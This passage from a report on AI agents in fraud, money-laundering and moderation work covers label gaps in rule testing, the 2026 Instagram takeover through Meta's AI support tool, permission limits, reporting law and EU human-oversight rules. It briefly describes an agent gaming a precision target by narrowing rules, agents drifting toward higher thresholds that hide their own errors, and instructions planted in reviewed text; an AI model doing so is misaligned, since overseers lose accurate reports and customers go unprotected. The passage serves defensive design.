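An agent with precision as its only target will tend to narrow its rules further, because a rule that flags only the month's most blatant fraud has a precision of 100%. The eBay study avoids this problem by comparing precision at equal recall. A new rule that found the same 500 cases with 4,000 alerts would have a precision of 12.5% and be a real improvement.

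### Payments and cases without labels

The example assumes that the bank knows how many real cases each rule finds. That requires labels recording whether each case was really a violation, and many cases have none. When a bank blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder disputes it, so the bank may never learn whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer who gave up. Cases below the threshold usually go unlabelled too, because nobody investigates them.

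Filling the gaps in the labels with assumptions distorts the replay. If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, the rule that blocked those payments appears to have no false positives. If it counts every unreviewed case as innocent, all the extra alerts from a lower threshold appear to be false, so lowering the threshold seems pointless. An agent working from such data would tend to raise thresholds. Each increase would leave another group of cases unreviewed and unlabeled, so the next replay couldn't reveal the mistake.

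Tan and colleagues estimate what happened to blocked payments from slightly less risky ones that went through. That may be a reasonable guess, but random samples from both sides of the threshold provide direct evidence.

Below the threshold, the bank can send a random sample to reviewers. In the example, the new rule drops 6,000 alerts, 100 of them real. If reviewers examine one in 20 of the dropped alerts, they will check 300 and should find about five real cases. Each stands for 20, so the estimate is 100. More generally, if πᵢ is the chance that case i entered the sample, then

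estimated real cases = sum of 1/πᵢ over the real cases found

This lets the bank sample more heavily just below the threshold, where a small change matters most, and still get an unbiased total. The estimate is rough, because five cases out of 300 are consistent with anything from about 30 to 230 lost cases. But 300 reviews take only 25 hours and would very probably reveal that the new rule was missing something.

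To learn about payments above the threshold, the bank has to let through a few that it would normally block. eBay approves a small control group of transactions whatever their scores, and Qu and colleagues used that group to test their rules. If a bank would normally block 5,000 payments a month but lets one in 100 of them through, and half of those let through are frauds averaging £200, it loses £5,000 a month. It could limit the loss by excluding very large payments from the sample, but then it would learn nothing about them.

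Platforms have an easier job here because removed posts still exist, and reviewers can label a random sample of them without putting any back online.

### The attack on Instagram accounts

An agent that handles one account at a time can also do widespread damage, because attackers can repeat whatever works. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and update profile settings, typically responding in under five seconds. On 31 May, Meta discovered that outsiders had used one of its AI support tools to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug in separate code, which meant the system did not properly check whether the person requesting a password reset was entitled to one.

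*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported, based on internal documents that the New York Times had seen, that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached about 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The affected accounts included the Obama White House's old account and those of a home-security company and a senior US Space Force official. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept attackers out even after a reset. This may explain why some affected accounts were not breached.

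The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225 and date the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it. That total is probably an upper bound, though The Decoder reported it as a minimum. In its letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the logins.

The attackers could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. Meta says it doesn't know what they saw, which suggests its records were not detailed enough to show what happened inside each account.

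On the day it discovered the attack, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links. It also required anyone logging in to an affected account to pass a security check, and promised to fix the check that had failed before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their passwords, and leave its other AI support products running.

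Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". That may well be true, and an ordinary web form with the same bug could have been just as dangerous. But it isn't very reassuring, because an agent that can reset passwords is only as safe as the checks behind it. Removing that power could also mean that fewer people recover hacked accounts. Meta says its support agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who did so by 30% last year.

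### Limiting the damage one change can do

An agent is safer with only the permissions its task requires. An agent that tunes rules needs to read past cases and save a draft, but not to release it. An agent that helps people recover accounts can pass each request to a separate service that verifies the owner and permits a change to that account only. Meta's check failed, so a second, independent check is worth adding, such as a warning to the owner and a delay before the change takes effect. Text under review can contain instructions aimed at the agent, so the limits have to be in software that the agent can't alter, as in the Coinbase system, where no rule can overturn the riskiest or safest scores.

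A change with wide effect should also need a second approver who did not propose it. Human review of new rules is optional in the Coinbase system. Making it compulsory would take little time compared with reviewing individual cases. An approver who spends eight hours on a rule change affecting 50,000 merchants spends about half a second per merchant. The approver should read a sample of the cases the new rule adds and drops, because the 100 lost cases may not show up in the averages in the agent's report.

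Caps limit the damage when both the agent and the approver are wrong. Coinbase caps new rules at five a week, but this doesn't limit how many people each rule affects. Its other limit does this better, because it rejects any rule that matches more than 2% of honest payments in earlier data. At WeChat Pay's scale, even 2% would be a million merchants, so a large company also needs a cap in absolute numbers. WeChat Pay's first model passes a fixed number of merchants to a second model for ranking. With that kind of limit, a bad change can select the wrong merchants but can't increase the number sent to the next stage.

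A recovery tool can be set to pause automatically when it reaches a daily cap on password resets. The Instagram attack affected an average of about 770 accounts a day. Whether a cap would have stopped it depends on how many genuine resets the tool normally handled.

The company also needs a version history that records who or what wrote each change, its replay results, who approved it, and exactly when it took effect and stopped applying. Without those times, the company can't work out whom a bad version affected.

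Finally, a team should practise rollbacks, including finding the people affected and reversing the decisions made about them. Restoring an old rule can be as simple as switching off the new one, as in eBay's design, but that doesn't undo earlier decisions. Someone still has to release held payments and reopen accounts, and money that the new rule let through may be gone. Michigan was still settling claims over its automatic fraud findings more than eight years after switching them off.

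## Reporting people to the police or a financial intelligence unit

A company can reopen an account it froze by mistake, but it can't undo a report that police have already read, and the person named in the report may never find out about it. Banks must send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to their country's financial intelligence unit, which collects them and shares them with police. American platforms must report child sexual abuse material (sexual images or videos of children) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes the reports on. In both cases the law punishes a failure to report much more readily than a report about an innocent person, so companies have a reason to set their software to report too much.

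### When a bank must report a customer

Under the US rule, which appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more in total if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide where it came from.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules.
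- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The bank must file its report within 30 days of detecting the suspicious activity, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also phone the police immediately.

The beach café from the section on Starling and FIS shows how these grounds differ. Splitting up cash to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold is a crime called structuring. The café's $9,500 might be structuring, but FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, says in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a sum near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report. The bank needs some reason to think the owner is avoiding the threshold. Before reporting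 the deposits as merely unusual, the bank has to look for an innocent explanation, and a busy July would probably be enough.

British law puts much of the duty to report suspected money laundering on each bank's nominated officer, who receives suspicions from staff and decides whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency. Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the officer commits an offence by failing to report "as soon as is practicable" after receiving information that gives reasonable grounds to suspect laundering. An officer who suspected nothing can still be guilty if a reasonable person would have been suspicious, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

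No statute defines suspicion. The National Crime Agency's *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025) cites *R v Da Silva* (2006), in which the Court of Appeal described it as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". A vague feeling of unease is not enough. The agency won't say which facts meet the test and leaves that to the reporter.

This is a low threshold. Suppose a bank correctly estimates a one-in-ten chance that a customer's money is criminal. That chance is probably more than fanciful, so the bank should report the customer, even though nine out of ten such reports will concern innocent people. A bank therefore can't judge an agent's SARs only by how many of the reported customers turn out to be criminals. It also has to check whether the evidence justified suspicion at the time.

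### Whether an agent can decide alone

The US rule makes the bank responsible for reporting and doesn't require a person to make the decision. The most useful official answer on automation is the OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), written to a bank that wanted to file structuring SARs directly from alerts, with no manual investigation and a narrative written by software. The OCC concluded that its own regulations allowed this under the conditions the bank had proposed.

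The process covered only American consumers with a structuring alert and no other warning signs. A case went to an investigator if there was an earlier SAR on the customer, a wire transfer to a high-risk country around the same time, any new alert in the 90 days after filing, or a follow-up request from police. Staff also checked a sample of the filed reports by hand.

The OCC's reasoning matters more for agents than the result. The OCC read "has reason to suspect" as requiring some diligence, with more needed for harder judgements. Software can fairly easily spot a run of cash deposits just under a threshold, but deciding that a payment has no reasonable explanation takes more judgement and may need a manual review. If the bank's concern were that the café's takings had risen too fast, that would be one of the harder judgements.

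The letter covers one bank's fixed scenarios and was written before language-model agents existed. The OCC gave no opinion on whether the process satisfied FinCEN's parallel rule, or whether automatic reports would qualify for the legal protection banks normally get when they file. It worried mainly about suspicious activity going unreported and said very little about innocent customers. FinCEN left the letter untouched in 2025. An American bank could therefore make a reasonable case for letting software file simple structuring reports, but it would have a much weaker case for letting an agent file every kind of SAR alone.

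In Britain the nominated officer can't be software. HMRC, which supervises some smaller businesses' compliance with money laundering rules, tells its staff in *Nominated Officer* to check that the officer is an employee senior enough to act independently. An agent can investigate and draft reports, as several banks' agents already do, but the officer is responsible for the decision. The National Crime Agency warns that "suspicion should not be inherited", referring to banks that report a customer only because the police have asked about them. The same principle seems to apply to an officer who signs whatever an agent recommends.

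Requiring the officer to approve every SAR does not control an agent's decisions to close alerts. Section 331 applies to information that reached the officer through an internal report. If an agent closes an alert and tells nobody, the officer may never receive anything to act on. Prosecutors and regulators can still pursue the bank for failing to report, but the officer's personal liability, which is meant to keep the officer careful, may not cover the agent's mistake.

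### A report that the customer can't challenge

An American bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR), or anything that would reveal that one exists, except to the authorities and in a few other cases. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. British law makes it an offence to tip off a customer about a report. These rules exist because a launderer who knew about the report could move the money and destroy records.

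But the same secrecy excludes the person most likely to notice a mistake. The café owner can't explain that a festival came to town, because she doesn't know about the report. Suing is little help in the US, where the law protects banks from liability to the people they report. British customers can ask a bank for the data it holds about them. According to A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG Final Amendments To Part 1 of AML/CFT Guidance*, the industry body that writes guidance for British finance has revised its advice on answering these requests when a bank has made a report. The bank must still avoid tipping the customer off.

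The authorities correct few of a bank's mistakes. The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy nearly 90 officers full-time for a year. The agency gives no feedback on individual reports and can't promise that anyone will read a particular one. Most reports stay for six years in a database that accredited officers can search, so an unread report may come up a year later when a detective searches for the same name in an unrelated case.

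Review inside the bank is the customer's main remaining protection. The reviewer should look for an innocent explanation, because the customer has no chance to respond to the suspicion. Before deciding, the reviewer can ask the customer ordinary questions, as long as they don't reveal the suspicion. Besides sampling closed alerts, a bank should have someone reinvestigate a sample of the suspicious activity reports it files, because no one outside the bank is likely to complain about them.

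Such checks depend on records. US law requires a bank to keep each SAR and its supporting documents for five years. But FinCEN says the law doesn't require a bank to document a decision not to file, and that "a short, concise statement" is usually enough if the bank chooses to do so. Banks also don't have to separately review, after filing, whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN said it issued this guidance so that banks would stop spending resources on work that doesn't help investigators.

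That advice is sensible for an analyst who has been writing three paragraphs about each false alarm, but poor for a bank that uses an agent. Software can log its searches with almost no extra work, and the bank needs those logs to check the alerts that the agent closed.

### Known files and new ones

Platforms use two quite different methods to find child abuse material, and "AI detection" can mean either.

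Matching compares a file with a list of files that someone has already identified as abuse. Software reduces each file to a short code called a hash. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Other hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, tolerate resizing and small edits, so they catch altered copies but occasionally produce a false match.

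A classifier uses patterns in other images to estimate whether a previously unseen one shows abuse. Only classification can find new material, which may show a child who is still being abused, but it makes more mistakes. Suppose people upload a billion photographs, including 1,000 new abuse images, and a classifier finds 90% of the abuse images but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 innocent photographs. It would flag 900 abuse images and about 10,000 innocent ones.

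In 2022 Kashmir Hill described one such photograph in the New York Times. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the image, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. According to Hill, a Google moderator would have looked at the picture before the report went out, but the moderator may not have known why the father took it.

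A match can be misleading too. It shows that a file is the same as one on the list, but if someone wrongly added a crude joke to the list, every copy of it will match. A match also doesn't show who uploaded the file, which matters when hackers have taken over the account, as they had in one of the bans described earlier.

### Wilson, Miller and the unopened file

American police may need a warrant to open a file if no one at the company has looked at it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private papers, including emails, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Police can repeat a company's search without a warrant, but they can't go further without one.

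Two older Supreme Court cases show when the government needs a warrant to examine something a private party has already opened. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, and its staff read the suggestive labels but didn't watch the films. The FBI needed a warrant to watch them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), courier staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and federal agents could reopen it and test the powder without a warrant.

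*United States v. Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) began when Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known abuse images. Google reported them without any employee opening them. An officer in San Diego viewed them without a warrant, then used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court threw out Wilson's conviction because Google's report had given only a general category for the images, and the officer learned a good deal more by looking at them. A Google employee had presumably seen a matching file before, but that file belonged to someone else, so Wilson still had a right to privacy in his own files.

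The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Miller* (2020). Google had matched two of William Miller's files, and again no one at the company opened them before a detective did. The court reasoned that a hash match made it virtually certain that the files were identical to ones a Google employee had already viewed, so the detective learned nothing that the private search hadn't already revealed. Miller had not disputed the accuracy of the matching. A California appeals court used similar reasoning in 2020 to uphold the search of the same four images in Wilson's separate state prosecution.

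In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth Circuit that a match alone didn't permit police to view an image without a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Holmes* (2024), which concerned images that Facebook had reported, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply this good-faith exception.

*Miller* probably helps police less with new images than with known ones, because its argument requires an earlier viewing of the same file, and a classifier's output can't provide one. If no employee has looked at a newly classified picture, police would be wise to get a warrant even in states covered by *Miller*. A classifier's score may also be weaker grounds for a warrant than a hash match, particularly if the company doesn't disclose how often the classifier is wrong.

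NCMEC faces the same problem because the Tenth Circuit treated it as part of the government for this purpose in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). Stanford researchers led by Shelby Grossman described the practical effect in a 2024 study of the reporting system. When a platform doesn't say an employee viewed a file, NCMEC may be unable to open it, and police have to get a warrant just to find out whether the report is worth pursuing.

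### How useful the reports are

NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023, partly because it began letting companies combine duplicate reports of the same viral post. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty said in a video deposition played to a New Mexico jury that both the quality and quantity of reports had severely declined in 2024 (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*).

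McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with police. Meta was repeatedly reporting the same viral posts and memes. Its reports on hacked accounts named only the original owners, which led investigators to the wrong people. About two-thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units, the police teams that handle these cases, were declining Meta's tips. Under cross-examination, McNulty said that NCMEC had seen improvement over the last two years or so.

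Police were still complaining in February 2026, when the Guardian reported that investigators blamed Meta's AI moderation for large numbers of useless tips. New Mexico officials described many of the tips in court as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied that federal law was responsible for the over-reporting (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

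He has a point, because a platform that knows about apparent abuse material must report it, and in 2024 Congress increased the fines for not reporting. But the law lets the platform decide most of what goes in a report, so Meta could have added that a login looked hacked. The testimony also doesn't show how many of the bad tips came from AI. Hash matching alone could have produced the repeated memes.

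The clearest figures on AI concern Amazon. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it was gathering to train AI models. NCMEC said that police could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they didn't include the source of the files. Amazon replied that it had deliberately set its scan to flag too much to avoid missing anything. That is a good policy for cleaning training data, where a false alarm removes only one picture, but a poor one for reports meant for the police.

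Sending fewer reports isn't automatically better, because investigators can't follow up abuse that no one reports, even if their queue is short. According to Fortune (2026), the jury at the New Mexico trial, which ended with a $375 million consumer-protection penalty for Meta, also saw internal estimates that encrypting Messenger would affect Meta's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases.

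### The case against making someone look

After *Wilson*, the obvious remedy is to have a platform employee view every file before reporting it, which also lets the employee filter out memes. If viewing a file takes a minute and getting a warrant takes police two hours, viewing 1,000 files takes about 17 hours and saves police up to 2,000.

The drawback is that viewing child abuse material can harm the moderators who do it. At one minute per report, viewing 20.5 million reports would take about 340,000 hours, or 200 people working full time. Limiting each person to two hours a day would raise that to about 800 people, and many reports contain more than one file. A large company could afford this, but the harm to moderators would remain. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist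 diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to documents filed in a lawsuit in 2024. These moderators had sued, so the diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but they are enough to treat the harm as serious.

Blurring images can reduce moderators' exposure somewhat. In a 2020 experiment, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease blurred images and let people reveal only the parts they needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making their decisions less accurate. But blurring could create a new legal argument, because an officer who opens the full picture would see more than the moderator did.

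Delaying a report for human review can also do harm. A new image may show a child in immediate danger, and a report held until a moderator returns on Monday could arrive too late. The platform can send an urgent report at once, marked as unviewed, and have someone look at the file while police apply for a warrant.

A law that required viewing might also defeat its own purpose. American courts have mostly treated platforms' scanning as private because the companies choose to search and federal law doesn't require them to. If Congress told them how to search, defendants would argue that the platforms were acting for the government and needed warrants.

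Human viewing is most useful for newly classified images, because the software is least reliable on them and no one has looked at them before. Viewing an image again when it exactly matches a well-checked list adds almost nothing to accuracy, although it may mean police don't need a warrant. A platform could view a sample of those matches and remove any memes from the list so that it doesn't report them thousands of times. For hacked accounts, the useful evidence is in the login history, which a reviewer can check without opening the picture.

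## European rules on which decisions need a person

European Union law requires a person to be involved in only some decisions about bank customers and platform users, and at different points in the two industries. From July 2027, a bank will have to involve a person when it refuses a customer or closes an account under the money-laundering rules. Under the EU's platform law, software can ban a user on its own, and a person must be involved only if the user complains.

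| Provision | Where a person is needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Accepting, refusing or dropping a customer, or changing the level of checks | Adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless an exception applies | In force since May 2018 |
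| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 20(6) | Complaints about moderation decisions | In force for all but small platforms since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of "high-risk" systems | Postponed to December 2027 for most uses that matter here |

### What a bank can leave to software

Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, lets a bank use automated processes, including AI systems, to make decisions on three conditions. The software may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who its customers are and whether their activity makes sense. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention". The customer must also be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

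| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require a person? |
|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing a new customer | Yes |
| Keeping a customer or closing the account | Yes |
| Making or refusing a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer | Yes |
| Increasing or reducing the checks on a customer | Yes |
| Holding one payment from an existing customer's account | Not listed |
| Closing an alert | Not listed |
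| Reporting a customer to the financial intelligence unit | Not listed |

An EU bank could therefore let an agent close alerts alone, at least under this article. But if closures feed into something on the list, such as the bank's software putting the beach café on lighter checks after three closed alerts, a person has to be involved in that step.

The article doesn't define meaningful human intervention or specify when it must happen. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which suggests that the person should act before the decision takes effect. If an agent closed the café's account on Monday and an analyst first looked at the case on Friday, the owner might already have been unable to pay her staff.

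The limit on data is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own searches. A news report about the owner may well be acceptable, because the authority's draft guidance lists reliable open sources among those a bank can use to update a customer's file. Shopping data that the bank holds for marketing probably isn't acceptable. The bank should give the agent no tool that can reach such data, rather than rely on a written instruction to avoid it.

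The right to an explanation has an exception for reports of suspicion, which the bank must keep secret from the customer. Suppose a bank reports a customer and then closes her account. She can ask why, but the bank can't mention the report. If the suspicion was its only reason, the bank may have no honest explanation to give her.

Article 77 does more to ensure that closed alerts can be checked later. A bank must record each assessment of whether activity was suspicious, including the information it considered and the result, even if it decided not to report. It must keep the record for five years after the customer leaves. The bank may store a reference to the information instead of a copy, but only if nobody can alter that information, so a link to an editable customer file isn't enough. The American guidance described in the previous section doesn't require banks to document decisions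 not to report.

Banks can also share information about risky customers through formal partnerships. They may share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight, and a bank that receives it must make its own assessment before acting on it. Without these safeguards, a customer could lose accounts at several banks because of one agent's mistake.

### What the supervisor expects of automated closures

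The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines on monitoring customers in June 2026. Under the draft, a bank could close an alert automatically only if automated analysis showed no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that the final version came out on 2 December.

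That condition is nearly circular. An agent that wrongly closes an alert has usually missed the warning sign, so it will judge that the closure meets the condition. The draft's other requirements are more useful. Banks would have to test their monitoring regularly and complete a documented validation when they materially change how it works. Replacing the language model behind an agent ought to count as a material change.

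The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) raises the problem of tools bought from outside suppliers. The draft required a bank to get enough information from the supplier to explain and challenge the tool, but not to understand the full technical workings of the model. The association, which represents payment companies, wanted AMLA to confirm that this didn't require access to source code, model parameters or training data. That seems reasonable for parameters, since a compliance officer could learn very little from billions of numbers. But a bank does need the version history, the tool calls and its own test results, and a supplier shouldn't be able to withhold those as trade secrets.

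AMLA is also consulting on outsourcing guidelines until 26 February 2027. Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) says a bank would remain responsible for compliance whatever it outsources. The draft distinguishes a supplier that performs the work from one that provides software for the bank's own staff. The supplier of an agent that investigates and closes alerts could fit either description, because the agent is software that does the work of an outsourced analyst.

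Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, wants AMLA to ban automated risk profiling for detecting crime. It cites Dutch findings of discrimination by banks and a March 2026 report by the country's audit office which, by the group's account, found no evidence that banks' money-laundering checks work. The discrimination is a serious objection because a rule or model can repeat it across millions of customers. But analysts can discriminate too, and the lack of evidence for the current checks doesn't show that manual ones would work better. Privacy First also concedes that large banks may need automated systems. Its complaint that AMLA's consultation questions addressed firms and ignored their customers is harder to answer.

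### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, applies to both banks and platforms. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

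A company could try to avoid the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having someone click "approve" on each recommendation and saying that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a version of this argument much harder to defend in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and cited trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

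The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated profiling, so no person was involved in that part. On the score's effect, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

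Part of the reason was that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain it because it had never seen the calculation.

A fraud score that an outside company sells to many banks is the closest match to the SCHUFA case. If banks close nearly every account with a score above 90, the seller may be making the decision in the legal sense. An agent inside one bank is less similar, since the bank both runs the agent and closes the account, and the customer knows whom to ask. The bank could argue that SCHUFA doesn't apply and that its analysts make the decision.

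A company that says its staff make the decisions would have to show that they do. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that a company can't avoid the rule with a token human review, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff made the decisions, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

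Neither court set a percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. The planted cases described in the section on Michigan would be better evidence. If analysts correct 35 of 50 wrong recommendations, the bank has a good argument that they make the decisions. That argument is very weak if they correct only two, even if the log names many reviewers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports that Uber's software had deactivated drivers without human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* places the conduct between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber plans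 to appeal and that the company says its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute decisions.

The temporary deactivations are most relevant to fraud teams, which often treat a freeze as a harmless precaution while they investigate. The authority found that a temporary block affected drivers significantly because they couldn't earn. The owner of a café that can't use its bank account, or of a shop locked out of the Instagram account it sells through, could argue much the same. So under the GDPR, a hold not listed in Article 76(5) may still need a person to decide it unless one of the exceptions applies.

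In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must give people an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula isn't. For an agent's decisions, this favours the changed-detail tests described earlier over the agent's written rationale.

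In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The AI Act's main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, most of which are covered by the list of uses in Annex III. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system, understand its limits and override it, and must be aware of automation bias. Whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

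Most agents in this report fall outside these duties. Point 5(b) of the annex to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. An agent that investigates stolen-card payments therefore isn't high-risk under that point. The annex doesn't list money-laundering monitoring by banks or ordinary content moderation, so agents that do this work don't need the exemption.

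The exception is narrower than it may sound. It applies to the creditworthiness entry and doesn't remove a fraud system from the rest of the list:

- If a bank reuses a fraud agent's output to decide who gets a loan, the agent is helping to assess creditworthiness, and the bank can't count on the exception.
- Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A modern AI version of Michigan's system could well be high-risk for that reason. The original probably wouldn't be, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.
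- Point 4 covers AI that helps decide whether to end a working relationship. A system that dismisses delivery riders for suspected fraud may fall under it.

A separate ban, in force since February 2025, applies to AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An agent that starts from the café's deposits is much less likely to fall under the ban than one that rates customers by age, nationality and neighbourhood.

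The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days before that. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that have their own EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, a public body that uses AI to look for benefit fraud has to comply with the GDPR but not Article 14.

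### Platforms can decide first and involve a person later

The DSA lets a platform remove a post or ban an account with no human involvement. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. So does someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The smallest platforms, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt.

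The arrangement saves a lot of work. If software removes a million posts and 2% of the users complain, reviewers have 20,000 cases to examine instead of a million. But the other users get no review, including those who were right and didn't know it or gave up. For a removed joke, that may be acceptable. It is less so for a banned seller, who loses income while waiting for an answer. (The seller may also be able to rely on the GDPR, which the DSA doesn't replace.)

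The wording does not make entirely clear how much the person must do. It could mean that a reviewer examines every complaint, or, more loosely, that software drafts the answers and qualified staff supervise the process, perhaps by checking a sample. The looser reading is hard to reconcile with "not solely", because any complaint outside the sample would get a purely automated answer.

Users can't complain effectively about a decision they don't understand. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the platform must explain what it restricted and for how long, the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual rule it applied, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. These legal duties partly overlap with the Oversight Board's proposals to Meta. A notice that a user "broke our rules on fraud" without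 identifying the conduct would probably not comply.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and give these indicators for each official EU language. But Article 15 doesn't define what counts as an error. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, 8,000 of them wrongly, and the platform restores 800 of those after users complain. If it counted only the restored posts as errors, it would report an error rate of 0.8% instead of 8%.

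Regulators have begun to examine complaint systems. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users give explanations or evidence when they appealed. If the finding is right, even a careful reviewer wouldn't have learned from an appeal that hackers had taken over the account. The following month, Ireland's media regulator opened an investigation into X's complaint system. Earlier in 2025, AliExpress had made binding commitments to the Commission that covered its complaint system. None of these actions was mainly about whether a person or software had decided the complaints.

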